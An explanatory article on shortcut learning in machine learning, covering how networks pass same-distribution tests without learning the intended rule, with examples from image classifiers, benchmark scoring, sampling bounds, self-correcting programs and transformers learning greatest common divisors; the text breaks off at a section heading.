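# Shortcut learning: how AI systems pass random tests without learning the intended rule

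## What a shortcut is and how random tests are scored

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to learn rules that score well on the usual test of a task but differ from the rule the test's makers intended. A developer collects examples with their answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs match those answers. Nobody writes out the rule, and many rules can match the same examples. To test the system, developers usually set aside some examples at random before training and count how many it gets right afterwards. But a pattern that runs through the whole collection also appears in the examples set aside, so a system that relies on it passes. Researchers knew versions of this problem as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered them under one name.

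### Stars and moons

A simple example is a neural network (layers of simple numerical units, with connections whose strengths are adjusted during training) trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that kept this layout. When position no longer matched category, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' position and ignore their shape.

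Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. Counting white pixels is a third rule that separates the categories, because the moons were smaller. All three rules agree on pictures that keep the original layout and sizes, so no number of extra pictures of that kind can distinguish them. The main lesson of The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), a retelling by three of the same authors, is that position and shape are both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn the one people prefer. The network's design did matter, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken the position shortcut.

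Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel. The second contains the rules that get the training examples right. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new examples from the same source; memorising the training pictures is an extreme case. The third contains the rules that also work on new examples, including position, pixel count and shape. The fourth contains only the intended rule, the one the makers of the test meant to check. Here that is shape, the only one of the three that still works when positions and sizes change. A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples from the same source but fails when some regularity in the inputs is gone.

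A same-distribution test, also called i.i.d. (for "independent and identically distributed"), draws its questions at random from the source that supplied the training examples. It catches overfitting, but a system can do well on it by being roughly right on the most common inputs. An out-of-distribution test uses questions that differ systematically from the training examples, chosen so that a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. If the sizes of the stars and moons vary at random, the pixel-counting rule fails, but the position rule still passes as long as the objects stay in their usual corners. An out-of-distribution test therefore exposes only the shortcuts that its changes break.

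Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should clearly change the inputs and still have a well-defined right answer, which rules out, for instance, training on photographs and testing on white noise. They also want most current models to struggle with it, so that researchers spend their effort well, but a test that every model passes can still rule out a shortcut.

### Two older cases

Psychologists found the same problem in animals. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes showing the horse number cards, alternating between trials where the questioner knew the number and trials where nobody present did. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew and in 8% of the 49 where nobody knew. With large blinders on, the horse was right 89% of the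 time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number. More of the usual exhibitions, where the questioner knew the answer, would never have revealed this.

A horse can easily still get cues when the questioner doesn't know the answers. In one batch of calendar questions asked this way, Hans got 4 dates out of 14 right, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four. Hans stopped getting dates right when they were more remote.

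In the other case, rats in an Oxford laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, although rats have at best crude colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues have this story from Nicholas Rawlins, who told it to one of them in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

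### Where partial success earns credit

In the star and moon example, every answer is either right or wrong. Many tests instead give partial credit, which is a score above zero for something only partly right. An all-or-nothing score is 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. A test can give credit for partial success at three places, and people often confuse them when discussing test scores.

One kind of partial credit is given within a single answer. The sum 4,217 + 1,365 is 5,582. A system that never carries would answer 5,572, which has three of its four digits right. This answer scores 0.75 if each digit is graded separately and 0 if the whole answer must be correct. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of physics problems, gives partial credit for the share of a question's sub-answers that fall within tolerance. The model GPT-5.5 scores 0.583 with partial credit and 50.0% on the benchmark's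 strict pass/fail measure. GLM-5 scores lower with partial credit (0.351) than on the strict measure (45.2%), which could not happen if the strict measure required every part to be right. *PhysMent* attributes this to GLM-5 reaching correct final values while missing the steps between, so the two measures evidently check somewhat different things.

A program can also earn partial credit when a benchmark runs several tests on it. Suppose ten tests check a sorting program, and seven of them use lists that happen to be in order already. A program that returns its input unchanged passes those seven and scores 0.7 without sorting anything. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which compares coding agents, scores software repairs the same way: a patch that fixes seven of ten target tests gets 0.70, though the benchmark itself counts the task as unsolved.

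Partial credit can make models easier to rank. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, four of the models earn full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%. But a change that lacks an essential property could still earn points on other criteria, so the benchmark caps the score of such a run, for example at 0.60.

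Averaging over inputs is the easiest form of partial credit to overlook, because an ordinary accuracy figure does not look like partial credit. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a well-known classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, since people mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand. If 950 of 1,000 test photographs have the usual background and 50 have the two backgrounds swapped, a rule that looks only at the background scores 95% and gets all 50 unusual photographs wrong. The same rule would score 50% on a stratified test set, which gives rare kinds of case as much weight as common ones.

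Stricter marking of each item does nothing about this. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, defines its strict accuracy over a set of tasks D as

$$Acc(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tau \in D} \mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ passes all required checks}].$$

The bracketed term is 1 or 0, so a half-finished task scores 0. The total score is the average over all tasks, so a system that fails every task of one rare kind and passes the rest scores 1 − p, where p is that kind's share of the set.

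### Failure to learn, or a legitimate feature?

Calling position a shortcut assumes that the system was meant to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues make this assumption. They say that a shortcut reveals a mismatch between what people intended and what the system learned, and that a good score on a dataset should not be mistaken for the ability the dataset's name suggests. But they grant that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and that it need not be the rule humans use. In medicine, for example, the aim may be to do better than people do.

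Some researchers have tried to define shortcuts without relying on an observer's judgment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. A system that relies on the spurious part is learning a shortcut. This definition is precise, but taken strictly it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape fully determines the answer and position adds no information even in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, which seems right.

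An opposing argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier go wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers go wrong on them because they are sensitive to patterns that really predict the answer, whereas many researchers had regarded these examples as bugs. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two possible answers written as y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero by some margin. It is robustly useful if that remains true after the worst small change an adversary could make to x. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robustly useful.

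Ilyas and colleagues' central experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled. They trained new networks on it and gave them the normal test, with unaltered pictures and correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when the target classes were picked at random, and 43.7% when all the pictures of one class were assigned the same other class. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% is more telling because the visible content of those training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have failed the normal test. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability to imperceptible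 changes is a "human phenomenon", since a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

Critics replicated most of these results but disputed the interpretation. Eric Wallace argued that knowledge had leaked into the second network from the first, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that something like this happens, but replied that only the invisible features could have transferred. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never claimed bugs play no part. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes bugs from features, using "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots of one particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard for "useful": if the invisible features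 were as good as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. These objections limit how much of the phenomenon the theory covers, but they don't overturn the finding that matters for testing, that patterns no person can see can account for a good part of a network's score on a same-distribution test.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that predictive features need not be either real patterns or noise. Some may be artefacts, which are systematic products of the way an instrument processes a signal. One example is the overshoot that appears when an analyst approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves. Whether the overshoot is a legitimate feature depends on what the user wants it for. In a heart recording, it helps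 to locate the beats, but someone who used it to read the heart's voltage and set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Another 36% called it irrelevant to the task, 28% harmful, and 18% unlike anything a person would use (a paper could give several reasons). Only 4% relied on the definition from statistics, that the correlation is not causal. Each problem needs a different test, and a test built for one can miss another. For example, online abuse does target minority groups, so a filter that treats any mention of them as a sign of abuse may generalise quite well to new comments, but it will still penalise innocent ones.

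If a shortcut is a failure to learn the task, testers have to state the intended rule beforehand and then write questions on which rival rules give different answers. A high score on a same-distribution test is weak evidence that a system learned the intended rule, and the test may even favour the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simple class of models, that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training source. If instead a predictive regularity is a legitimate feature, the same-distribution test fairly measured what the system was trained to do. Failure elsewhere then points to a requirement that nobody built into the training, and there is nothing wrong with relying on a regularity that will hold wherever people use the system. Testers who take this view have to describe the conditions of use. Bell and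 Wang complain that researchers rarely do so, although no rule can work under every conceivable change of inputs.

The two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. Engstrom and colleagues write that models must learn "the right features", and someone has to specify which those are. Both views lead to out-of-distribution tests, but they disagree about whether a failure is the fault of the system or the specification. There is least room for disagreement in arithmetic, where the rule can be written out in full and every sum has one right answer, though a tester must still decide how long the numbers may get.

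## What passing a random sample of tests can prove

A same-distribution test can limit how often a system goes wrong. Let e be the share of inputs on which a rule gives the wrong answer, with each input weighted by its chance of appearing in the test. A single random question fails to expose the rule with probability 1 − e, and n independent questions all fail to expose it with probability

$$(1-e)^n \le \exp(-en).$$

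A rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of answering 100 random questions without a mistake, and a 5% chance of answering 300 without one. For an error rate of e and n questions, this chance is about exp(−en). Setting it to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/e, so a tester needs about 3/e questions, with no wrong answers, to exclude an error rate of e with 95% confidence. Excluding an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions, and excluding one in a million takes about 3 million.

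The 95% is the chance that the test would catch a rule with that error rate. The chance that a rule which passed is good also depends on how many bad rules the tester tried. If the tester tries 1,000 rules, each wrong on 1% of inputs, on 300 questions, about 49 will pass. To have a 95% chance of catching all 1,000, the tester needs about 990 questions.

Most benchmarks report an average instead of requiring a perfect run, so a rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs scores about 99%. Increasing the test from 300 questions to 30,000 reduces the typical sampling error from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.06, but the score stays near 99%. A system that has learned the intended rule but misapplies it 1% of the time would get the same score.

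Neither calculation shows which inputs fail. Suppose a program adds ten-digit numbers correctly unless a carry has to travel through six or more columns in a row, each with digits that add up to 9. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so six given columns all do so one time in a million, and fewer than two random pairs of numbers in a million trigger the fault. The program passes 300 random sums more than 99.9% of the time. Yet it always gets 9,999,999 + 1 wrong, and sums like that come up whenever a counter rolls over. In computer science terms, the program is nearly perfect in the average case (over random inputs) but fails in the worst case (the hardest single input).

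The bound also applies only to questions from the source that supplied the test. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions by writing out every step. On new expressions whose written-out steps stayed within the maximum length used in training, it got at least 99.6% of final answers right. Accuracy was 79.0% when the steps ran up to a quarter over that limit, and 9.7% when they ran to more than five times the limit. The last figure is about what guessing would give, since the answers were single digits.

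Examples that a system has trained on give weaker evidence than fresh ones, because the training algorithm chose its rule by looking at them. An algorithm that searches through enough rules will find some that fit by luck. The standard correction, which Yang and colleagues prove in an appendix, charges each rule for the length of its description. Write every possible rule h as a string of |h| bits, in a code where no string is the beginning of another. Allow a total failure probability of δ, and give each rule a share of it equal to δ · 2^(−|h|). For any such code these shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−en) equal to a rule's share and solving for e shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

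$$\frac{|h| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs about 70,000 training examples. Testing on questions kept out of training requires fewer examples for the same guarantee, but the number rises when developers use the same questions to choose among several systems.

### When one answer is almost always right

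A test can draw its questions evenly from a whole class of problems and still hardly test the rule if one answer is correct for nearly all of them. A standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause lists a value for each of three variables, and it is satisfied if at least one of those variables has the listed value. The problem is to decide whether the formula has a solution, meaning an assignment of values that satisfies every clause. A large formula made of random clauses almost always has a solution if it has fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never does if it has more.

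A program that prints "unsatisfiable" without reading its input is right on more than 99.99% of random formulas with 100 variables and 600 three-variable clauses. Each clause excludes one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. A formula has 2^100 possible assignments, and the expected number that satisfy it is 2^100 × (7/8)^600, or about 1/49,000. The chance that the formula has any solution cannot exceed that number. The program will therefore answer 300 such formulas in a row correctly at least 99% of the time. The sampling bound still holds, because the program's error rate on this source of questions is tiny.

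On a stratified test set, with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, the constant answer would score only 50%, but satisfiable formulas are too rare here to find by drawing at random. A tester could instead construct them by picking a hidden assignment first and keeping only the clauses that it satisfies. In those clauses, a demanded value agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, so the demands on each variable lean towards one value. This creates a new shortcut, because a program could beat chance by counting demands, without searching for a solution.

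Milder skews are common in number theory. Two random whole numbers have a greatest common divisor of 1 about 61% of the time, and the Möbius function is 0 for about 39% of whole numbers.

### Why training finds shortcuts first

When several rules fit the data, the sampling bound gives no reason to expect a system to learn the intended one. Which rule it ends up with depends on how it learns. A simple example uses three random bits, each written as +1 or −1. The majority rule gives whichever value appears at least twice, and the parity rule gives the product of all three.

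Any one of the three bits predicts their majority 75% of the time, since it is wrong only when both of the others disagree with it. A network learns by small adjustments that each reduce its errors a little, so it can start by copying one bit and improve from there. For parity, one bit predicts the answer only 50% of the time, and so do any two, because the remaining bit is equally likely to flip the result or leave it alone. The score therefore stays at 50% until the network uses all three bits, although experiments have found hidden progress inside networks that are learning parity.

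Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, write such rules as sums of products of bits, which makes the difference visible:

$$\mathrm{Maj} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3), \qquad \mathrm{Parity} = x_1x_2x_3.$$

The majority has three single-bit terms, and parity has none. A partial rule of this kind is wrong on the other 25% of cases, and those errors push the network to keep learning. An easy rule becomes a lasting problem only when it makes few errors or none.

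Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data to see which rule networks learn when several fit perfectly. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly. The first number separated the two classes at a single cut-off. Each of the others put the classes in five alternating bands, so a rule using it needed four cut-offs. To find out which numbers a trained network relied on, they shuffled some of them across examples, which broke their connection with the class. When they shuffled the simple number, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the banded numbers at once did not affect accuracy, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple number reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the bands.

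Results were similar for pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the vehicles to use.

In these cases the simple feature predicted as well as the others, so a test drawn from the same distribution could not reveal that the networks relied on it. In another version, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% predictive and left the complex ones perfect. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, and scored 94% to 95% on new examples when 100% was possible. A tester who did not know that a perfect rule existed would have no reason to find that score suspicious.

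Shah and colleagues also proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output), on a simplified version of the data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously for such networks, because earlier demonstrations had depended on datasets with hand-built features. It is still a conjecture that the shortcuts in ordinary photographs or text are the simple features in this sense.

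Gradient starvation may explain why the network stops learning other features once it has learned an easy one. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which with two classes is log(1 + exp(−m)) for each example, where the margin m measures how confidently the network gives the right answer. Each example changes the network's connections with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and 0.0067 when m is 5. So once an easy feature has brought an example to a margin of 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning any other feature. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved for a simplified network with two interacting features that strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

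They illustrate this with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can get every position right by following the arrows, and then has no errors left to learn chess from. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the harm comes from failing to learn chess. They also point out that starvation can help when the dominant feature will hold wherever people use the system, because ignoring the weaker features protects the system from overfitting.

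In one experiment, networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no rule based on shape alone could exceed 75% accuracy. The digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on those pictures but 23.7% on test pictures where colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey versions of the pictures scored 73.0%.

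Another experiment used photographs of celebrities, sorted into blond and dark hair. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. An ordinary network averaged 94.61% accuracy, but only 40.35% on the subgroup where it did worst. When Pezeshki and colleagues changed the training penalty so that features would compete less, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose to 83.24%, while the average fell to 91.64%. This supports their explanation, though they had tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

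Neither account predicts which feature a network will learn easily. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks of three designs on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all determined the class equally well. They then mixed the attributes to see which one the networks followed. Networks of every design followed colour by a wide margin, whatever their random starting point. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than gender, and more on gender than age. Scimeca and colleagues explain these preferences by the length of each cue's shortest description. Far more settings of a network's connections produce rules with short descriptions than rules with long ones, so training is more likely to produce a rule with a short description.

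Description length can't be the whole explanation, because the size of a feature's values matters too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had conflated. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right class, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values. Even the best possible classifier would give the shortcut some weight, because the two features were correlated. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier.

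Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied more on the less predictive of two features when they made it large enough relative to the other. When this shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times larger than the core feature, adding layers increased the bias towards it. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, showed little bias. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied more on whichever object covered more of the picture, even when its colour was the poorer guide to the class. This could help to explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object. Enlarging a circle doesn't make the rule about its colour any simpler, so researchers still lack a single measure of how easily networks learn a feature.

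The design of the network also affects the outcome. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a small white patch to each training picture, and the patch's position revealed the class. All their networks did almost perfectly on test pictures with the patch and much worse on pictures without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, which fits their insensitivity to position in the stars and moons example. Vision transformers that receive position information lost the most in the results, but the abstract singles out the ones that don't receive it, so that part of the ranking is doubtful.

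### What a network does where it has no data

When a pattern holds in every training example, the network's behaviour on inputs that break the pattern depends entirely on which rules it tends to learn. Abbe and colleagues use the example of a majority vote among three voters, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, where voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then zero in every training example, so adding any multiple of it to the majority formula gives another rule that fits the training data perfectly.

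They proved for three simple kinds of network that training picks the rule with the least weight on products of many bits, which they call the minimum-degree solution. Here it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3),$$

which uses products of two bits at most. This rule agrees with the majority on all six voting patterns seen in training. If voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives +1, although the majority voted no. In experiments, transformers tended towards the same solutions, but some other designs and very high learning rates weakened the tendency. Abbe and colleagues use the result to explain why networks trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones, where bits that never varied in training start to vary.

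Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about description length. Under the sampling bound, a shorter rule that fits the data needs fewer examples for the same guarantee, so a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits is a good choice for a same-distribution test. But if some shortcut fits the data and is shorter than the intended rule, this learner will never pick the intended rule.

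In one example, the task is to recognise a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two can be shorter than one that compares the lengths of the blocks, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies. Seeing more strings of up to four symbols would not help, but seeing longer ones would, because the list would have to grow and would eventually be longer than the general rule.

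Real training only approximates a search for the shortest rule, so Yang and colleagues also tested networks. They planted six different shortcuts in the arithmetic task, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer in training. Transformers that saw all the written-out steps scored 99.7% to 100% on same-distribution tests. When the shortcut no longer matched the answer, they scored 0.3% to 14.7%. Between 69.7% and 99.3% of their answers were the ones the shortcut predicted, so they were not simply confused by unfamiliar input. Transformers of the same size that saw only the current subproblem, which did not include the shortcut, still scored 86.0% to 99.7%.

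### When random success is nearly enough

For some problems, a program that is right on most random inputs can be used to compute the right answer on every input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990) introduced this method in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. The simplest case is linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. The inputs come from a finite set in which addition wraps around, like hours on a clock.

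Suppose a program P computes such a function f and is wrong on a share e of the inputs. To find f(x) for some particular x, pick an input r at random and compute

$$P(x+r) - P(r).$$

If both of P's answers are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). Whatever x is, r and x + r are each uniformly random, so P gets each one wrong with probability e. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is therefore at most 2e, even though the two inputs are not independent. This bound holds for every x, including those on which P itself always fails.

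For example, let f(x) be the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, and suppose that P is right on every input from 0 to 100 except 50. With r = 20, P(50 + r) − P(r) = 86 − 39 = 47, which is the correct value of f(50). Of the 101 possible choices of r, only r = 0 and r = 50 give a wrong answer, because both require evaluating P at 50.

Repeating the calculation with fresh random values and taking the most common answer makes errors rarer still. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each try fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority of five tries fails less than once in 10,000. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, considers a program that is wrong on a fifth of inputs. Each try then fails up to two-fifths of the time, so right answers still outnumber wrong ones, but it takes about 130 tries to bring the failure rate of the majority answer down to 1%. The method is no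 longer guaranteed to work once P is wrong on a quarter of inputs, because a single try may then be wrong half the time.

The same step works even if the program consistently reverses its answers. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) applies it to a program that should report one particular bit of its input. On all but a share α of inputs, the program either always reports that bit or always reports its opposite. Combining two answers cancels any reversal, so each try recovers the bit with probability at least 1 − 2α.

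All this assumes that P is mostly right, and Blum and colleagues also showed how to check that without a list of correct answers. The tester picks random pairs x and y and checks whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y). For functions of bits, the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) state that if P passes this check with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on all but a share ε of inputs. That function may be the wrong one, because a program that always answers 0 is linear and passes every time. For the function that gives the remainder on division by R, Warmbrand's guide therefore also checks that raising the input by 1 raises the answer by 1 (again with wrap-around).

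Random self-reducibility makes correction possible. A function f has this property if, for every x, f(x) is easy to compute from the values of f at a few other inputs, each drawn from the same distribution as the test questions. Linear functions have it because of the two facts used in the proof, that x + r is uniformly random for every x and that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Multiplication has it too. To multiply x by y, the corrector splits each number at random into two parts, uses P to compute the four products of the parts, and adds them up, with a small adjustment for wrap-around. Polynomials of degree d over a finite field also have it, but correcting them takes d + 1 calls to P, so the chance of an error on each try can be up to (d + 1)e.

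Parity is a linear function of bits, and both ideas in this section apply to it. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a network is right on 90% of random inputs to a parity problem, any other parity rule agrees with the network on at most 60% of them, and a corrector can use the network to get the right parity of every input. A good score on random inputs therefore proves a great deal on this task, even though the task gives a learner no partial rule to start from.

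The guarantee applies to the program and the corrector together. P is still wrong on the same inputs as before, and the person who wrote the corrector supplied the knowledge that f is linear. Blum and colleagues also require the corrector to be genuinely different from a program for f, so this method can't be used on the faulty adder, where the corrector would have to add numbers itself. The random inputs must also be drawn from the whole set. A good score on four-digit numbers allows corrections for four-digit numbers but proves nothing about longer ones.

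Most tasks have no known structure of this kind. For example, nobody knows how to combine a picture of a star with a random picture so that the result looks like an ordinary test picture and its label reveals the label of the star picture. If 3-SAT were randomly self-reducible with all the questions chosen in advance, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems, would collapse to its third level, which few complexity theorists expect. Another way to get assurance about single inputs is to train a model to prove each of its answers to a verifier.

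## Experiments on arithmetic and logic, where the right rule is known

In arithmetic and formal logic, a short program can often compute the right answer to any question. Experimenters can therefore write as many test questions of a rare kind as they need and compare a network's wrong answers with those other rules would give. The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and most learn one task from scratch.

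### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. Euclid's algorithm is the usual way to find it. The algorithm replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller, and repeats this until one number is 0 and the other is the GCD. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to read the digits of two numbers and write the digits of their GCD, with no intermediate steps. Charton drew both numbers at random from 1 to a million and kept drawing new pairs during training, so the networks had almost no chance to memorise test questions.

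Charton used two test sets of 100,000 pairs. One came from the same source as the training pairs. The other was stratified, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. To make a pair with GCD k, Charton picked two random numbers with no common divisor greater than 1 and multiplied both by k.

With numbers written in base 10, the best network got 84.7% of the random pairs right. On the stratified set, it gave the right answer for only 13 of the 100 GCDs: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. It was wrong on almost every pair with any other GCD.

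The high score follows from how often each GCD occurs. Two random whole numbers are both multiples of k with probability 1/k². After division by k, they have no common divisor left with probability 6/π², or about 0.608. Their GCD is therefore k with probability

$$P(\gcd = k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Adding this up over the 13 values that the network had learned gives

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{1}{25}+\dots+\frac{1}{100^2}\right) \approx 0.608 \times 1.387 \approx 0.843.$$

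Charton reported the best of six runs, which may explain why the measured score is slightly higher. GCDs of 1, 2, 4 and 5 account for 82 of the 84 points. Only about 15% of random pairs have one of the 87 GCDs that the network had not learned, and nearly half of those pairs have a GCD of 3.

In a sample run in the manual for Charton's software, *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), a network reached such a score after only six minutes of training on numbers in base 1000. It gave the correct GCD for 8,323 of 10,000 random pairs, and those 8,323 pairs had only eight different GCDs among them. The GCD was 1 in 5,949 of the 10,000 pairs.

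Charton found that three rules predict nearly all the answers of these networks:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer (99.9% of the time).
2. The GCDs that a network gets right are products of the primes that divide the base, up to some power of each.
3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest of these products that divides it.

In base 10, pairs with a GCD of 15 therefore get the answer 5, pairs with a GCD of 48 get 16, and pairs with a GCD of 7 get 1. The networks appear to check the last digits of both numbers. The last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4, 20, 25, 50 or 100. Divisibility by 3 depends on every digit, so the last digits alone don't show it.

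The GCD of two numbers doesn't depend on the base they are written in, but the networks' scores do. In base 11, the best network scored 61.8% and got two GCD values right. In base 211, it got only GCD 1 right and scored 61.3%, about what a program that always prints 1 would score. The best result was 96.8% in base 420, where the network got 38 GCD values right. Since 420 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digits of a number written in base 420 show whether it is divisible by each of the four smallest primes. The probabilities of those 38 values add up to 96.6%, close to the network's score. Even this network would be wrong whenever the GCD is a multiple of 11, which happens for one random pair in 121.

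Making the network larger barely changed the score. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer transformer with 714 million scored 93.4%. Two older network designs gave broadly similar results, so the shortcut is not limited to transformers.

### Small primes learned late

Some networks learned more after long periods without progress. One network using base 1000 had learned 13 GCDs after 84 rounds of training, each with 300,000 new pairs. For the next 100 rounds its training error stayed flat. Then its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% in round 188 to 93% in round 193. By round 220 it had also learned multiples of 3 such as 6, 12 and 15, for a total of 22 GCDs. In base 2023, learning small primes late raised the score on random pairs from 63% to 91%.

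Researchers call such a jump grokking. The term originally meant that a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. Charton notes that this can't have happened here, because the training pairs were always new and the network had nothing to memorise. The two cases share only the sudden improvement after a long plateau.

Charton describes the method the networks learn as a sieve. A network first sorts pairs into classes by the divisors it can detect, then answers with the smallest GCD in the class, which is also the most common. When it learns to detect a new prime, each class splits into pairs whose GCD is a multiple of that prime and pairs whose GCD is not. This method is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, but a sieve that detected every prime and prime power up to 100 would get every GCD up to 100 right. The networks therefore differ from a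 correct method for small GCDs only in how many divisors they have learned.

### Changing the training pairs

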